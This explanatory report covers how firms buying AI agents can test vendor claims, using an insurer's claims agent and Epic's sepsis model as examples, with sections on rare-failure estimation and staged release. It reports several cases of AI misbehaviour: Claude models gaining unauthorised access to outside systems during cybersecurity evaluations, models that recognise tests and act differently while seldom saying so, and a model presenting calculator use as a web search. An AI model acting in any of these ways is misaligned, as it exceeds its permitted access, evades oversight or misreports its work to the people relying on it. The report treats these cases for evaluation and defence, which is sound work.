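The insurer can't learn from its past projects how often this particular agent gets a deadline wrong. The supplier knows more because it has seen the agent fail in its own tests and hears other customers' complaints, but it also wants to make the sale.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, is the classic account of this problem. Suppose half the AI claims agents on the market are good, each worth $1 million a year to an insurer and costing its supplier $700,000. The other half are bad, each worth $200,000 and costing $100,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $600,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a good agent, so suppliers of good agents leave the market, and buyers who realise this won't pay more than $200,000 for what remains. Selling a good agent for $850,000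 would benefit both sides, but the buyer has no reason to believe a supplier who says its agent is good.

Akerlof's buyers hold back because they know they can't tell good products from bad ones. Firms that buy AI without checking it may believe the seller, or expect failures to harm their customers rather than themselves. If a vendor adds AI to software they already use, they may never separately decide whether to buy it.

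AI also differs from used cars because the seller lacks some of the information too. The supplier has never seen this insurer's old policy wordings or its customers' messages, so nobody knows how the agent will handle them until someone tests it on them.

### Demonstrations and benchmark scores

Suppliers choose the examples in a demonstration. If an agent fails one time in three, a supplier who runs 15 conversations will get about ten successful ones and can show only those. This needn't be dishonest, since most people would choose examples that work for a sales meeting.

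A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, is harder to rig, but its tasks may be very different from the buyer's. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on healthcare, attributes most failures of predictive performance to differences between the patients in the evaluation and the patients in the hospital that uses the model. The insurer has the same problem if a benchmark contains clear questions about one policy, but its customers ask about two claims at once under a policy it stopped selling in 2011.

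An average score can also hide rare but expensive errors. Suppose the insurer could compare two agents on a full month of 50,000 conversations. The first gets 1,000 wrong and scores 98.0%, and the second gets 950 wrong and scores 98.1%. But the first agent's errors include five of the $20,000 deadline errors, and the second's include ten. The five extra deadline errors cost $100,000 a month. The second agent makes 55 fewer errors of other kinds, which saves only $5,500 if each costs $100, so it costs the insurer $94,500 a month more than the first despite its better score.

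### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals are the best-measured case of buyers relying on a seller's figures, because researchers can compare a model's warnings with what happened to the patients. More than half of US hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems. Epic added a model to it to warn staff early of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The software recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, as MedCity News (2021) explains.

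Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

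The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of patients, NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* reports. Random alerts for 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model, which caught 33%, did nearly twice as well as chance. But only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

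Epic disputed the study's conclusions, replying that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors had otherwise missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Those 183 patients could matter a great deal, though they amount to about one for every 38 patients with an alert. Epic also offered a more favorable comparison, reporting in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that its model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older scoring method. However, a model can flag fewer patients than SIRS and still be wrong about seven in eight of those it flags.

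The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. But a hospital buying an early-warning system needs to know how well it detects cases that clinicians haven't yet noticed. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The model had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

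Buyers were unlikely to discover this from the sales material. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the Michigan researchers complained that performance documents for such models were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. Hospitals also could not rely on each other's results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the original model.

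Epic released a new version in 2022. The company said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that it had begun work in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, so the criticism can't have been the only cause. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

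The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). At each site, they set the new version's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases and compared it with the original at the same catch rate.

| Model and test | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
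|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Original, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| New version, same four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |

Epic's AUCs for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outside researchers measured. But even an accurate AUC leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that gap. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at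 Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining 70% meant catching at most about 42% of all cases there.

All four health systems had first adapted the new version to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without that adaptation. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Which hospitals test what they buy

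Several national surveys have asked hospitals whether they test predictive models on their own patients. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published the first results in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using answers from 2023. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias (different error rates for different groups of patients).

The share has since risen. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy by 2024, and 57% for bias. Another 11% had tested some or a few for accuracy, and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that reported testing none. The survey asked for a response from the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer.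 If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, any results probably influence few decisions.

Independent hospitals tested their predictive models least. In 2024, 41% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in a larger system. The gap had widened from a year earlier, when the figures were 44% and 66%. Government-owned hospitals (53%) and small, remote "critical access" hospitals (59%) were also behind. Far fewer independent hospitals use predictive models, which limits how many patients the gap affects.

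Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and about half of the hospitals didn't respond. "Tested" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick check in a spreadsheet.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models they had built than ones from their records supplier. Staff who can build a model can also test one, so a hospital that buys because it lacks those staff has to trust the seller. The reasons Nong gives for the lack of testing include cost, missing skills, weak incentives, and a belief that testing isn't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. She also thinks some hospitals underestimate the harm, which is the only one of these reasons that could count as overconfidence.

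How thoroughly hospitals test their models also does little to explain which ones adopt newer systems first. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers three checks on predictive models: testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after release. About a third of hospitals with such models did none of the three for most of their models. Of those hospitals, 28% already used generative AI in their records software, compared with 61% of hospitals that did one check and 40% of those that did all three.

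The choice of records supplier made a larger difference. Among Epic's customers, 49% used generative AI, compared with 16% among customers of its rival Oracle. Many hospitals seem to adopt their supplier's tools as they are offered, and an executive can do that without any strong belief about how well the tools work.

### Confidence in suppliers' AI

A survey commissioned by AuditBoard (2025), which sells risk-management software, looks more like direct evidence of overconfidence. It covered more than 400 risk, compliance and audit staff in the United States, Canada, Germany and Britain. Of the respondents, 92% were confident in their visibility into third-party AI use, but only two-thirds of organisations formally assessed the risks of third-party AI. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least a quarter were confident without having made a formal assessment.

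AuditBoard calls this overconfidence, but the two questions measure different things. A risk manager can have a complete list of the AI tools her firm buys, and so be right to feel confident in her visibility, without having assessed any of them. Communicate's *AI overconfidence has led to 'policy-practice gap', study finds* omits this distinction and reports that 92% were confident in their third-party AI use, rather than in their visibility into it. The respondents also weren't the executives who approve purchases. A better test would be to have each firm list its suppliers' AI, then compare the list with what its software contains.

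### What sellers can reasonably refuse

Suppliers have some good reasons to disclose less than buyers want. Rivals could copy a supplier's training data or source code if the supplier disclosed them. An error rate for each type of claim reveals much less about how the agent works, but competitors would use it in their sales pitches. The first supplier to publish its failures may look worse than rivals that publish nothing. A buyer can reduce this disadvantage by asking every bidder the same questions and treating a missing answer as a bad one.

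Tailored testing is expensive when a supplier has many customers. Epic's new model runs in 731 hospitals. If a separate test for each hospital cost $20,000, one round would cost nearly $15 million, and a major update might require another. Supplying testing tools that each buyer runs on its own records is usually cheaper.

Buyers also control much of how a system behaves. Epic can't promise a certain number of alerts when each hospital sets its own threshold. This is a fair defence against complaints about too many alerts, but not against an AUC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Similarly, the insurer's supplier is responsible if its agent misreads a clear document, but not if the insurer's policy documents contradict each other or the insurer set a payment limit too high.

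### What a buyer should ask for

The most useful item is a trial on the buyer's own records, which needs little from the seller beyond access and permission. The insurer could give the agent questions from old conversations and compare its answers with the policies. Suppose customers ask about deadlines in 500 conversations a month and the agent gets five wrong. The insurer would then find about ten errors in a thousand old deadline conversations, but probably none in a thousand conversations picked at random. Checking the thousand at 15 minutes each and $60 an hour would cost $15,000, less than one wrongly refused $20,000 claim.

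The insurer should write down the pass mark before it sees the results. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, recommend setting thresholds in advance for each stage from trial to full release, but treat them as provisional because only real use can confirm a system's value. Tests on old conversations are especially limited because a real customer would have reacted to the agent's answer and perhaps asked something else. The insurer also needs written permission for the trial because some model providers' terms forbid benchmarking.

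A supplier that already keeps records can break down its system's failures by type of case with little work, and the insurer can use that breakdown to decide where to concentrate the trial. The insurer should ask how many cases of each type the supplier tested, what it counted as an error, and which cases it left out. The Epic study shows why the last two questions matter.

American hospitals have had a right to some of this information since January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), suppliers of federally certified records software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its known risks, the data behind it and how well it performed. In October 2026, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that removes this requirement. Most of the rule takes effect in late December and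 the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office argued when it proposed the change that nobody had demonstrated a clinical benefit from these disclosures. That may be true, but a fact sheet that doctors never open could still help the person choosing the software. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion, but this covers the whole rule, including many changes unrelated to AI. Hospitals that want this information will have to negotiate for it, which will be hardest for the small independent ones that test least.

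APRA found that firms' contracts seldom covered model updates, incidents or audits. Teys and Gordon (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, set out terms that would fill these gaps. They work at a law firm that advises on such contracts, so they have an interest in recommending more negotiation, but they admit clients often report that the big model providers won't negotiate. They advise buyers to press for the terms anyway and, if that fails, to record what they couldn't find out and why they accepted the risk.

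Notice of model changes is probably the most useful of these terms for the effort it takes. The supplier only has to send a message, and without it the insurer may be unable to show a court or a customer that it decided similar claims consistently. The insurer has to act on the notice, for example by rerunning the thousand deadline conversations, which takes much less work the second time because staff have already worked out the right answers. It should also ask to stay on the old version until it has done so, except for urgent security fixes.

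Notice of incidents at other customers gives the insurer information it can't produce itself. If the agent has been paying claims twice at another insurer, a prompt warning could prevent months of losses. Suppliers may worry about other customers' confidentiality and about admitting liability, so the contract could let them leave out names and describe only the failure, its cause if known, and how to check for it.

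Audit rights cost more, because someone has to do the audit and the supplier has to open its records. Teys and Gordon point out that these rights protect a firm only if it uses them. A small insurer might do better to split the cost of one independent audit with other customers, and to reserve its own right to audit for cases where the agent has caused serious harm.

The last item is a tested exit plan. Teys and Gordon suggest asking whether staff could return to manual work within 48 hours, using documented procedures. At ten minutes each, the insurer's 50,000 monthly conversations would take about 8,300 hours, or the work of 55 people. Keeping all 55 would cancel most of the savings, but the insurer could keep enough trained staff to handle payments and urgent claims, and practise the switch once a year. If it has kept none of them, it has also lost its best argument for the other terms,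 because the supplier knows it can't leave.

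## Testing for failure: how much evidence a release needs

Suppose the example insurer pilots the claims agent it has bought. The agent holds 300 conversations with customers, and claims staff read every one and find no serious mistakes. The project manager reports a 100% success rate and asks to release the agent to all customers. The pilot is evidence in the agent's favour, but it is much weaker than it sounds.

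### What 300 clean conversations show

An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 in a row without one. Agents with higher failure rates would do so even less often, so a pilot of 300 conversations with no serious mistakes rules out any rate above 1% by the usual 95% standard. It can't rule out a rate just below 1%, which would mean nearly 500 serious mistakes in a month of 50,000 conversations.

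The same reasoning works for a pilot of any size. The highest failure rate p consistent with n clean trials satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even complications. Researchers also use it to plan drug studies. Before starting *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, the research team calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000.

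At the $15 it costs the insurer to have someone check a conversation, the price of certainty rises quickly.

| Clean conversations | Failure rate still possible | Failures a month | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 | $4,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | $45,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | $450,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $4.5 million |

These rates are upper limits rather than forecasts, and the agent may be far better. But even if it were making 115 serious mistakes a month, a pilot of 300 conversations would show none of them half the time.

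The rule works only when there are no failures. After one failure in n trials, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, and after two to 6.3/n. Adding the limits from several sets of tests also overstates the total risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If the insurer runs 300 tests on deadlines and another 300 on payments, all without failure, adding the two limits gives 2%. But if the two failure rates added up to 1%, both sets of tests would come out clean only 5% of the time, so the correct 95% limit for the total is 1%.

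*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that a cautious limit on an error rate can backfire when it is used in a later calculation, and that it is better to use everything already known. If other insurers had found six wrong deadlines in 60,000 conversations with the same agent, 300 conversations without an error would barely change the estimate of one in 10,000. An insurer without such records has little evidence beyond its own pilot.

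### Why the true rate may be worse

The rule of three assumes that the pilot conversations are a fair sample of later ones. But a firm may invite its own staff or its most patient customers, and keep complicated claims out of the pilot to be safe. Suppose the agent fails in 0.1% of simple conversations and 3% of complicated ones, and a fifth of the insurer's conversations are complicated. A pilot of 300 simple conversations would have a 74% chance of showing no failures. After release, the agent would fail in 0.68% of conversations, or 340 a month.

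People who write test questions also tend to write them clearly, and small differences in wording can greatly change how often a model fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often five small models would give a harmful answer to 309 harmful requests and to 25 rewordings of each, which another model wrote without trying to trick anybody. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully. The worst of the 25 rewordings raised that chance to 19%. Questions about insurance may be less sensitive to wording.

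The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 conversations cover only 30 policy wordings, with ten conversations each, and the agent either understands a wording every time or misreads it every time. The insurer has then run only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%. If failures within a wording are partly linked, with a correlation of r, the 300 conversations are equivalent to roughly 300 / (1 + 9r) independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 55 independent conversations and a limit of about 5.5%.

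A clean result also depends on somebody recognising a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If the insurer's staff notice only 60% of serious mistakes, 300 conversations count as 180, and the limit rises to 1.7%, or more than 800 mistakes a month. If they check the agent's answers against the same outdated summary that the agent uses, they will miss every mistake that comes from the summary, however large the pilot is.

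Even an AI developer with full records can miss failures in its own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which took place in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, a scale few deployers could afford, and found nothing else as serious.

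Agents are harder to test because their errors compound. If an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of tasks without an error. To complete 99% of tasks without an error, it could get only about one step in 5,000 wrong. So even if the insurer tests each step separately 300 times and sees no failures, the agent could still go wrong in two out of five tasks. This calculation is too pessimistic when agents notice and correct their mistakes, but they can also build on an early mistake for the rest of the task. The insurer can measure the overall failure rate directly by testing whole claims, from the first message to the payment.

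### Tests that updates overtake

A thorough test takes time, and the system may change before it ends. Suppose the insurer's test lasts ten weeks and the supplier changes the model every six weeks. If the test begins the day version A goes live, the results mix six weeks of A with four weeks of B. By the time the report is ready, B has two weeks left. If the board takes longer than that to approve the release, customers will get version C, which nobody at the insurer has tested. Any ten-week test will include at least one change, whenever it starts.

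Each update also weakens the evidence the insurer has already collected. The new version may be better, but 30,000 failure-free conversations with the old version don't put an upper limit on the new one's failure rate. Repeating the test for every update, almost nine times a year, would cost about $3.9 million, nearly twice the $2 million a year that the agent might save.

If the supplier agrees, the insurer can keep untested versions away from customers by staying on a dated version until it has tested the next one. The insurer also needs a shorter test. If it can run each new version through a fixed set of old conversations in three days, then for more than five weeks of every six it will know how the current version performed on them. A short test finds fewer rare failures, so the choice of conversations matters.

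### Listing and ranking the failures

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to assess a product, begins with a list of the ways the product could fail. To make this list, the insurer should ask people who see different parts of the work. Claims staff know which policy wordings confuse new colleagues, the complaints team knows what customers misunderstand, and whoever connects the agent to the payments system knows what happens if a payment request times out and the agent sends it again.

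The team then multiplies the scores, which usually run from 1 to 10. Here are three of the insurer's failures, with plausible scores and estimated monthly costs.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpays a claim by $100 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 162 | $10,000 |
| Wrongly says the deadline for a $20,000 claim has passed | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 | $100,000 |
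| Passes a simple question to staff | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 | $50,000 |

Multiplying the scores gives wrong deadlines and overpayments the same product, although wrong deadlines cost ten times as much. Needless referrals, at 5,000 a month and ten minutes of staff time each, cost five times as much as overpayments but get a far lower product. This happens because the scores are ranks, and multiplying them treats them as amounts. Moving from 2 to 3 on the frequency scale may mean that a failure is ten times as common, but it raises the product by only half. The product is also a cruder measure than it looks, since it can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the multiplied score with a table that gives most weight to severity.

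Similarly, the insurer should estimate the frequency and cost of failures in real units wherever it can, and separately test every failure that could seriously harm a customer, however rare it seems. The first estimates will be guesses, so the team should replace them as results come in.

### Testing the severe failures deliberately

Only 500 of the insurer's 50,000 monthly conversations concern deadlines, so testing those directly takes far fewer conversations than sampling at random. If the agent handles 300 deadline conversations without a mistake, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate in such conversations, or five failures a month. Random sampling would require 30,000 conversations to establish the same monthly limit and would cost $450,000 instead of $4,500.

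The shortcut works only for failures that somebody has thought of, and only if the insurer knows which conversations could produce them. An agent might give a wrong deadline when a customer asks about something else. The insurer still needs to check some random conversations for failures nobody has thought of.

A firm should also try to make the agent fail, using old policies, two claims at once, or a customer who insists that a colleague already approved the payment. Finding a failure this way shows only that it can happen, so the firm needs a separate estimate of how often it happens before deciding whether the risk is tolerable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction about red teaming, in which testers search for inputs that cause a model to misbehave.

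The insurer should base the pass mark it writes down beforehand on the failure rate it can accept. If it will tolerate one wrong deadline a month, or one in 500 deadline conversations, then by the rule of three it needs 1,500 such conversations with no wrong deadlines. That is three months of records, which would cost $22,500 to check.

A test that allows no failures will reject many good agents. An agent that gets one deadline in 1,000 wrong is twice as good as the insurer requires, but has only a 22% chance of handling 1,500 without a mistake. Even an agent ten times as good as required would fail the test about a quarter of the time. If the insurer instead checks 2,400 conversations and allows one failure, the limit on the error rate stays the same and the agent that is ten times as good passes 92% of the time. The larger test costs $36,000.

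The team may be tempted to choose the pass mark after the test because it has usually spent months on the project and can find a reason to excuse any particular failure. Retesting until the agent passes has much the same effect. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. After a failed test, the insurer should fix the agent and retest it on new conversations, because a fix may work only on the conversations that exposed the problem.

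### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers are trying to estimate how often rare failures occur without running tens of thousands of tests. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a question that gets a safe answer in one run may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one in another. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

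In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures across far more questions than they had tested. They estimated each question's chance of producing the failure, then extended the trend in the ten highest estimates to larger sets of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces the failure one time in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it one time in 1,000. The natural logarithms of those chances are −9.2 and −6.9, so a tenfold increase in questions brought the logarithm a quarter closer to zero. Another tenfold increase should bring it to −5.2, so the riskiest of 10,000 questions would produce the failure about one time in 180.

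The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest question were that close, and 34% of all forecasts for that question were too low.

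A factor of ten is a wide margin for a business decision. If the insurer forecast the cost of its deadline errors with that accuracy, a predicted $100,000 a month could be $10,000 or $1 million. The board would still learn more from that forecast than from a pilot with no errors. The method also assumes that the test questions have the same mix as real ones, so it can't correct for a pilot full of easy cases.

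The insurer could try this without access to the model's inner workings. It might run 500 old conversations through the agent 100 times each and have another AI model check the 50,000 answers. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller, similar experiment. Their forecasts for the riskiest question were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, though the riskiest questions in their experiment produced failures often enough to make forecasting easier. Someone would need to supervise the checker. If the agent fails once in 10,000 answers and the checker wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the checker will flag about 50 good answers and five bad ones. A person could review those 55 in a day or two.

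Later methods need fewer samples but more access to the model. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in 10,000, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues used a similar correction to estimate events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of their estimates on the small model GPT-2 fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average.

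In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and devote more of their samples to half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. They pick out these answers using the model's internal signals, which a customer of a hosted model can't normally see. A developer could use any of these methods on the insurer's behalf, but most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones firms buy.

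The estimates can also be wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest events some methods found no failures and gave an estimate of zero, while another tended to overestimate. For wrong deadlines, the insurer should prefer an estimate that is too high, because a false alarm takes some staff time and a missed failure costs a customer $20,000.

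Replaying past conversations may be the most practical method for a firm that has them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write one instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies, then compared those rates with the rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

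The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The researchers expected that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this to the user as a search, but they later found that it did so in 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Overall, replaying was about as accurate as assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was under the previous model. But replaying was usually closer when a rate changed by half or more, and those are the changes a buyer most needs to know about.

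The insurer can replay its own records in the same way, but its agent also looks up policies and makes payments, so the test needs realistic copies of those systems. When OpenAI tested programming agents, it used another AI model to imitate their tools. Once that model had the original files and examples of real tool responses, a checker could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Replaying records still can't reveal the rarest failures. OpenAI says its own experiments couldn't detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and the insurer has far fewer conversations to replay.

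### Models that suspect a test

Buyers who can't run tests like these have to rely on the developer's, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

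A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and a model that always considers this might behave the same way everywhere. In Anthropic's own audit, internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test appeared to shape something it did in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. A buyer therefore doesn't know how to adjust the results.

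Reading a model's output may not show whether the model has recognized that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

This problem affects some failures more than others. A model that misreads a badly scanned policy will probably misread it in a test too, but a model that skips a tedious check and falsely reports having done it might behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The insurer should give less weight to a developer's tests for the second kind of failure, and ask whether the developer compared the model's behaviour when it did and didn't suspect a test.

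Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 labelled traditional tests as tests almost every time, but applied that label to only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The insurer's test conversations should use realistic customer names and contain the spelling mistakes, half-finished sentences and odd attachments that customers send, because placeholder names and perfect wording would strongly suggest a test.

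### Widening use in stages

Even good tests miss some failures, and a staged release limits how many customers those failures reach. Suppose the insurer first gives the agent 1% of its conversations, chosen at random, and has staff check every one. If the agent fails 1% of the time, the highest rate the pilot could not rule out, about five customers will experience a failure in the first month instead of 500 under a full release. If staff recognise failures when they see them, the chance that they find none is under 1%.

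If the first month is clean, the insurer can move to 10% of conversations. A clean month at that level gives 5,000 trials and a limit of 0.06%, or up to 30 failures a month at full scale. Reaching a limit of one in 10,000 would take six clean months at 10%. The insurer will therefore have to rely on its deadline tests for that failure and use the stages mainly to find problems that nobody predicted.

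Random selection matters because if the insurer starts with volunteers or the simplest claims, it repeats the pilot's bias on a larger scale. An update interrupts the count, so the agent should pass the fixed tests again before it moves up a stage. Jönsson and colleagues also recommend choosing what to measure before building the system. Otherwise, the insurer might find that it has no record of which policy the agent consulted and can't tell whether an answer was wrong.

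Staged releases can also fail because managers rush them. Once 10% of customers have the agent and nothing terrible has happened, managers may move to 100% because the quarter is ending. Firms can make this harder by writing down the conditions for each stage in advance, particularly if they include the conditions for moving the agent back a stage.

### Limits in place of knowledge

A firm that takes away an agent's power to do damage needs to know much less about how often the agent would misuse that power. Yang and colleagues call estimates of rare failure rates a prerequisite for safe deployment, because an agent can delete a database or make an irreversible payment. Executives may object that demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban, since exhaustive testing is indeed impossible. Both positions assume that the agent will have the power to do the damage.

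The insurer could use ordinary software to reject any payment by the agent above $500, stop all the agent's payments once they total $40,000 in a day, and hold each payment for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it. A fault that begins overnight can then cost at most $40,000 before morning, whatever its cause, even though the insurer still doesn't know how often the agent fails.

Deadlines need a different limit, because the harm comes from what the agent tells the customer. The insurer could pass all 500 deadline conversations a month to staff. At ten minutes each and $60 an hour, this would cost $5,000 a month. If the agent answered instead and got five wrong, the expected loss would be $100,000. Letting the agent answer would save money only if it made fewer than one such mistake every four months, or one in 2,000 deadline conversations. Showing that would take 6,000 tests without a mistake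 and cost $90,000, as much as paying the staff for a year and a half, and an update could force the insurer to repeat the tests. Passing these conversations to staff is plainly the better choice, so the difficulty of testing wouldn't explain a decision to let the agent answer.

Limits also have drawbacks. An agent that can't pay more than $500 or discuss deadlines saves less money, and waiting for a person may annoy customers. Staff who approve hundreds of correct payments may stop reading them. Payment limits also can't prevent some harms, such as a customer abandoning a valid claim because the agent's explanation was confusing.

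A firm also has to check that its limits work. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Telling the agent not to pay more than $500 is similarly weak protection if the payments system would accept $50,000. A limit in the payments system is much easier to test than the agent is. Someone at the insurer can request a payment of $501, see whether it goes through, and repeat the test after every update.

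## Approving the release: who can refuse and who pays for failure

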